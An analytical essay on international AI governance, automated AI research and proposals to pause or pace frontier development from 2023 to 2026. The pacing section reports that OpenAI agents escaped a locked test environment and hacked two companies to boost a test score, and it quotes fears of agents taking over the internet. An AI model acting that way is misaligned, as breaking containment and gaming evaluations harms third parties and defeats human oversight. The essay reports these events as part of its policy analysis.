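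In 2023, the AI safety community's hopes for international cooperation rested mainly on the major powers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues thought rivals would find it highly difficult to monitor each other, but that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. That November, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

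At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They promised to keep meeting but accepted no limits. Britain and the United States also announced government AI safety institutes to test frontier models.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, and named models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Several governments also agreed to connect their safety institutes in a network, and companies made the pledges that led to their safety frameworks.

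France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. The statement issued in Paris in February 2025 included one sentence praising the earlier summits. It concentrated on access, jobs and the environment, and did not mention catastrophic risk. About 60 countries signed it, including China. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." Britain also refused, partly because the statement did not address harder questions about national security.

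The safety community saw the Paris summit as a defeat, even though the earlier summits had created no binding rules that it could undo. Supporters had expected each summit to go further than the last and eventually to produce binding commitments. Instead, France dropped the subject of safety when it hosted, and the US government, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, publicly rejected it. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

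The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 attracted wider support, including from the United States, Britain and China. It dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation, and governments could agree to it easily because it required little of them. At the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

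The safety institutes have outlasted the diplomacy that produced them. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, and the British institute's finding about Claude Mythos 5.2 and evaluations shows that this testing can matter to people worried about loss of control. But they are national laboratories, and neither can stop a developer in another country.

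### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that no government had requested. Member countries would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers solved the alignment problem, which could take decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and the council would oversee a technical body that managed inspections.

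The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, so developers could not get around the ban by improving old models.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would watch the factories that make new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so a cluster at the limit would need

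10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years,

to reach the banned level, and longer in practice. It could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, however, so the cluster limit would do little to stop someone from secretly making runs that were supposed to have approval.

Limits on chips would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years:

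16 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6.

The draft therefore proposes restricting the research itself, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Kaplan's later disclosure that algorithms had driven most recent progress makes the restriction look more necessary but also harder to enforce, because ideas are easier to hide than data centers.

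Countries that refused to join the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency.

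### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*. In this year-by-year scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander prefers a global slowdown to relying on the companies, and *AI 2040* describes one version of such a slowdown in detail.

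In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records and large data centers' power use to find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers where each side can audit the other. Companies would keep training models under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those models, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

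| Question | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How much progress is allowed? | None toward superintelligence | Gradual, with a long pause at expert level |
| What happens to AI research? | Governments restrict it | Companies publish it |
| Who regulates companies? | Governments, under common rules | Each government, in view of the others |
| What deters cheating? | Sanctions, then disruption | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |

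Kokotajlo wants data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that without this deterrent, a failed deal would leave both countries with far more chips than before and therefore in a faster race.

The verification equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare, and according to the interview summary, it would initially cost less than $10 billion. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has a deadline. Alexander's main reason is that treaties weaken over time. Russia suspended New START, its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the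 treaty expired in 2026. He adds that better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on an ordinary university's hardware, and that a long delay would postpone AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

Plan A's supporters estimate a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

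### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September, AI was at the top of the agenda for their next summit because of worries about catastrophe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

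After the Washington summit, the United States and China announced that they would continue their AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not superintelligence specifically. Its stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two governments planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

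An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, and it resembles the early trust-building stage that Scher and colleagues propose. It does not limit training or allow data center inspections. The think tank IFP recommends a larger step, using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments have continued to compete over computing power since agreeing to discuss AI's dangers. In November, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

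### Cheating, deadlock and power

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. He also rejects the claim that Plan A would work without trust, because each side would have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

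Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. A government might hesitate to let a rival destroy its computing power if disputes are settled this way. A dangerous AI project could also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect. Experts might disagree about whether a country had started one, so either side could destroy the other's chips by mistake or on a pretext.

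One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better one. That is a fair defense of trying for a deal, but it doesn't explain why either government would accept the risk. MIRI's draft has clearer procedures, but it could leave the limits too high. If the council can't agree, the existing rules stay in force. That is usually the cautious result, but the limits have to come down as algorithms improve, and either country could veto a reduction. The technical body's director could lower them in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

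China may also see no need for a deal. Plan A assumes China will want one because it is falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. The author replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since both countries have to want one at the same time. Fear of losing control of AI could motivate both, but fear of each other tends to shift the bargaining advantage from one to the other.

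The most personal objection concerns surveillance. Under Plan A, monitors could read much of what people ask AI systems, in an economy that runs almost entirely on AI. The plan guarantees privacy for only a small share of computing power. Its author replied that the plan could still work with much more private use, and that power would be more concentrated without a deal. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that one to ten people might otherwise control superintelligence. Both replies show that the alternatives may be worse, but a government could still keep the monitoring and drop the privacy protections. Critics of the plans often treat tracking where chips are as equivalent to reading what passes through them, which is much more intrusive.

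### Why favor left and returned

Changed circumstances explain most of the fall. The United States signed at Bletchley under Biden but opposed the whole approach in Paris under Trump, and DeepSeek's success a few weeks before Paris had made the race with China look closer. People also learned that supporters had been too quick to assume governments would accept limits just because they had acknowledged a danger together at Bletchley.

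Interest in international agreements revived because the hacking abilities of Mythos and the incidents with rogue agents made American officials more worried in 2026, and Xi was willing to talk. It also revived because proposals to slow down American companies kept prompting questions about China. Lifland (2026), one of Plan A's authors, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

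Fashion had little influence on the drafts. MIRI wrote its treaty when hardly any government wanted one, which is the kind of preparation that makes sense under Kingdon's theory. Fashion may have more influence on the current optimism, which assumes that the great powers will agree to limits. That assumption failed in 2025, and so far the only new support for it is a dialogue and a promised incident channel.

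## Preparing for AI that speeds up AI research

Agreements between governments take years to negotiate, and AI may advance too quickly for that if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Since 2025, much of the safety community has wanted companies and governments to prepare for AI-driven research before AI systems do much more of it.

### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

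In automated AI research, AI systems do work that people used to do, such as writing code or running experiments. It becomes recursive self-improvement when the research produces more capable models, which then do more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves that term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a period in which this loop makes capabilities grow far faster than before.

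A company can automate its research without causing an intelligence explosion. It might automate its coding but gain little because its researchers have too few good ideas to test. Or it might keep improving its models for years, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is probably heading for a middle course, in which AI does most of the work while people choose the research directions and judge the results.

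The argument for preparing now has four premises. AI will soon do most AI research, and this will greatly speed up progress. Institutions will then be too slow to respond, and some useful measures will work only if people take them early.

### The feedback condition

Whether self-improvement accelerates or fades depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists' models of research express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do.

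Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also needs more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra effort by the extra labor gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

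| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24 and 48 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. At r = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall as researchers used up the available improvements. The formula can't predict how far software would improve before then.

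Compute limits make acceleration harder. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments, so doubling their number may not double the pace of research. If it raises the pace only by a factor of √2, the time ratio becomes 2^(1/r − ½), and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. But more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need. How much this helps depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Davidson points out that many improvements work best in large training runs, which is a reason to doubt that small models are enough.

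Estimates of r don't settle whether it is above 1. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software and found values both above and below 1. In 2025 Davidson and a colleague at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for explosive AI progress, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. These figures come from periods when people did the research and computing power was growing, so they may not apply to AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips.

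MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to avoid depending on r. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop. By their estimate, a given level of AI ability gets about 10 times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold, so the amount of AI research labor grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows about 4%. If the two were equal this year, total effort would rise from 2 units to

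25 + 1.04 ≈ 26 units

next year, a 13-fold increase. Progress would not increase 13-fold, because ideas get harder to find and many experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the underlying trends to slow. Their conclusion needs only a tenfold acceleration, however, and they expect it to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development.

### How much of the research AI already does

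Publications in the spring of 2025 made the first premise seem urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper appeared in March. The same month, METR published a way to track the length of tasks AI can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The company keeps its strongest models for internal use, and China steals one of them. *AI 2027* gave readers a sequence of events to argue about and showed how much could happen before the public saw a new product, though a scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

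The length of tasks that AI can handle has since begun to grow faster, and Anthropic estimates that it doubles about every four months. In March 2024, its Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that would take a person four minutes. A later model managed tasks of an hour and a half in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in 2026. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

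Anthropic has published figures on its own work building models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey used in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging their own productivity.

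Thomas Kwa, in an analysis that some of his colleagues at METR dispute, explains why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. If an engineer spends half the day coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole job speeds up by only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times.

People then have an incentive to write more code of less value, because code has become cheap compared with everything else they do.

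Choosing what to research may be the most important thing left to people. Anthropic tested how well models do this, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, given the outcome of the session, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models are improving, but not that they have better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

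In November 2026, METR assessed the effect on progress more directly. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

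Anthropic had written that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that making researchers about five times as fast would probably be enough. METR's result supports Redwood's argument, unless Claude's contribution grew about tenfold within months. But a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI can give research one large boost without making each later improvement arrive sooner.

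In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the first measure distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads by making consequential decisions, such as where to take the research next. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The percentage depends on where Anthropic draws the line between the two, so it will be most useful for following one company over time. In May, Clark had estimated a more than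 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Slow institutions and fast technology

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute how much a speedup in AI research would matter outside the laboratory. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organizations change. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

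They also doubt that AI is close to running its own research. Most evaluations use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Anthropic got a better result when it had agents look for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the task was much closer to the checkable tasks that AI already does well.

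MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow and see this as the reason to prepare. They imagine a century of technological progress, from 1925 to 2025, happening in a decade. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think, negotiate and hold elections at their usual speed, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

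This is a good reply when harm doesn't depend on society adopting AI. A criminal with a new hacking model doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures, and a company's agents can escape its control before anyone outside has used them. When harm does depend on adoption, as with mass unemployment, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that there will be more time. The remedies they propose, stronger institutions and a society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, are also forms of preparation. Their main disagreement with much of the safety community is that they think it overrates alignment and slowing capabilities, and underrates resilience.

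### What people would do in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for superintelligent AI to solve the problems that AI creates, because some of those problems will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and some solutions are available only before then. The clearest example is an agreement to share power, which rivals may accept while none of them knows who will win. The winner will have much less reason to sign it afterward.

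One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's priorities is preventing a seizure of power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but someone who controls enough capable AI may not need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and chip production across several democracies and keeping the best models available to many parties. This could conflict with nonproliferation, since wider access also helps terrorists, and the two writers offer no simple rule for balancing these goals. They also want early work on the legal rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. Few governments are likely to see these issues as urgent, but the first decisions about them could be hard to reverse.

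Other preparations concern models that companies use only internally. Many safety rules apply only when a company releases a model, so a company could use its best model for research for months without triggering them. California's SB 53 and the draft SAFE AI Act both cover this period of internal use. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It has also asked who around the world should be told if recursive self-improvement begins, which no reporting law yet addresses well.

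Companies have to protect models that can do AI research, and the methods behind them, because a thief could use a stolen model to do further research as well as use it as a product. But secrecy also kept the public from seeing most of METR's best evidence about the acceleration of research at Anthropic. Confidential reports to a government would partly solve this problem, provided that officials can understand the evidence and keep it from leaking.

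AI could also speed up safety research. Anthropic's supervision experiment used about $18,000 of computing power, so a company could afford to run thousands like it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI to help policymakers too, and would remove rules that needlessly keep officials from using advanced AI. But it is hard to check whether a model is trustworthy, whereas progress in capabilities usually has a clear score. If AI remains much better at work that a computer can grade, automation will speed up capabilities more than safety. The results of Anthropic's experiment already failed to transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models.

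Relying on slightly misaligned models is also dangerous. Favaro and Clark warn that rare faults could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, and some pacing proposals would limit the speed of self-improvement.

### Why preparation became a priority in 2025

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and MIRI made the possibility central to its early warnings. The Asilomar principles and companies' scaling policies also addressed AI that improves itself, and Dafoe discussed a similarly sudden advance in his 2018 agenda. People in the safety community had taken the idea seriously for decades without making it the focus of their governance work.

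Advances in AI and the weakening of other governance levers best explain why this happened in 2025. When Dafoe wrote, no model could do an hour of a software engineer's work, so a rule about AI systems that do research would have had nothing to apply to. By early 2025 models could do such tasks and were improving quickly. Preparation also became more attractive because the Paris summit had just dropped its focus on safety and the US government had become hostile to regulation. Researchers and companies could begin preparing without the agreement of either.

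The community also learned from METR, whose measure made a years-long trend easier to follow. Fashion probably affected how fast interest grew, because the three publications of that spring came from a small network and a vivid scenario can spread faster than the evidence behind it. In 2025 nobody had shown that AI was speeding up a company's overall progress, and estimates of r left it uncertain whether an explosion would happen. METR's findings in 2026 supported the bet on automation, but r is still unknown.

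## Pausing and pacing AI development

Preparing for automated AI research takes time, and the most direct way to gain time is to slow AI development. Proposals to do this differ in which work developers would stop and under what conditions they could resume it.

| Proposal | What developers do | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop, with no plan to restart | No date or condition | A company that quits frontier development for good |
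| Temporary pause | Stop for a fixed time | On a set date | The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 |
| Conditional pause | Stop on reaching a line | When safeguards are ready | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Speed limit | Continue, but no faster than a set rate | When a regulator lifts it | The growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act |
| Pacing | Continue more slowly, under any mix of limits | When safety work has caught up | A cap on the computing power used for capabilities research |

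The terms overlap, since a pacing plan can include a speed limit or a short pause in one kind of work. Some writers use "pacing" more broadly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts a temporary pause on all capability improvements as one way to pace.

### From taboo to open letter

Before late 2022, most of the safety community thought trying to slow AI was hopeless or harmful. Few politicians cared about AI, and many AI researchers already disliked talk of superintelligence. The developers most likely to hold back were those who took safety seriously, so restraint might leave AI development to careless rivals. In November 2022, Thomas Larsen and two coauthors argued on LessWrong that more people should work on buying time. Others replied that people trying to buy time would do outreach badly and provoke a backlash.

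Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, challenged this consensus in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She argued that people had dismissed slowing AI down without examining the idea. She noted that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and genetically modified food. She also questioned the assumption that developers were in an arms race, because winning is worth little if the resulting AI is likely to kill the winner.

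An example shows how racing can be a mistake even for the more careful side. Suppose a careful company's AI would cause a disaster with probability 20%, and a careless rival's with probability 40%. If they race, both cut corners, the probabilities rise to 40% and 60%, and each company wins half the time. The risk is then

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%,

which is worse than the 40% risk of letting the careless company proceed alone. With a smaller penalty for hurrying, racing would be the better choice, so the argument depends on how much competition reduces care.

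In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They wanted developers to spend the time on shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. No leading lab paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. Slowing down AI had been awkward to defend even within the safety community. After Grace made the idea respectable to discuss, the letter turned it into a political demand with tens of thousands of public supporters.

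### How pacing became a leading proposal

For the next three years, the community put more of its effort into evaluations and company policies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

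A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, as AISN's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing it. They did not ask for a commitment to use those tools. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly careful terms, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

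That September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, agents had worked together with fanatical devotion toward a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

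His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

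The second step ran into competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Whatever the suit's merits, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination that Amodei wants. If a law required each company to slow down, they would not need to agree among themselves to do so.

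President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later legislation. Amodei welcomed the accord because it endorsed steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads its terms as letting companies press ahead while policing themselves. Basu's reading seems more accurate, since outside evaluators can report how fast a company is moving but can't make it slow down.

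In his November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit on self-improvement would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. They would also face broader rules for pacing frontier development. For these, he favors a government-enforced if-then commitment that blocks models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

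He also wrote that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm, although Anthropic's leaked draft bill from a month earlier would have overridden several state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points but thought he was too confident that careful management could make the risks very small.

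### Moving chips away from capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. In 2022, Larsen had argued for buying time.

The plan begins with audited disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and which models and data it involved. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Any work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Computing power used to answer customers would also count if the company later trained a model on those answers.

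The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
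| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation shows why the delay is limited. If the company's total computing power quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on it recently has, then 15% of the total equals the original 66% after t years, where

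0.15 × 4^t = 0.66, so t ≈ 1.07 years, or 13 months.

From then on, the company's computing power for capabilities research would lag 13 months behind what it would have been without the cap. If the company's total computing power only doubled each year, the lag would be about 26 months. The calculation ignores improvements in algorithms and the choice of which experiments to run. Researchers with fewer chips would presumably drop their least promising experiments first, so cutting computing power by more than three-quarters should slow research by a smaller proportion.

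The companies being audited would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could do capabilities research on another firm's chips or label it as safety work. It could also mislabel work without intending to deceive anyone, since staff whose project is near the boundary will prefer the label that lets it continue. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable under these incentives, but estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is still far below 66%.

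Lifland and colleagues had suggested a solution to the labeling problem in August. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. An auditor would not need to decide what counts as safety, because a company that labeled capability work as safety research would have to share it with rivals and would gain little advantage. But publication would also give those capability improvements to China and everyone else.

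Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. The disclosures could be useful even without a cap, because companies are more likely to slow down if they can see that their competitors have.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most new abilities come from models getting better at predicting text, so developers should track that directly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token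 a probability of 50% would have a loss of

−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69,

and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely choices, in this case two.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he doesn't know which abilities. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross the first until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as developing a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal is a conditional pause on better pretraining, though it uses the language of pacing.

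The limit could apply soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one.

Kaplan supports using loss as one measure among several. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, and they can measure it before the later stages of training begin. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

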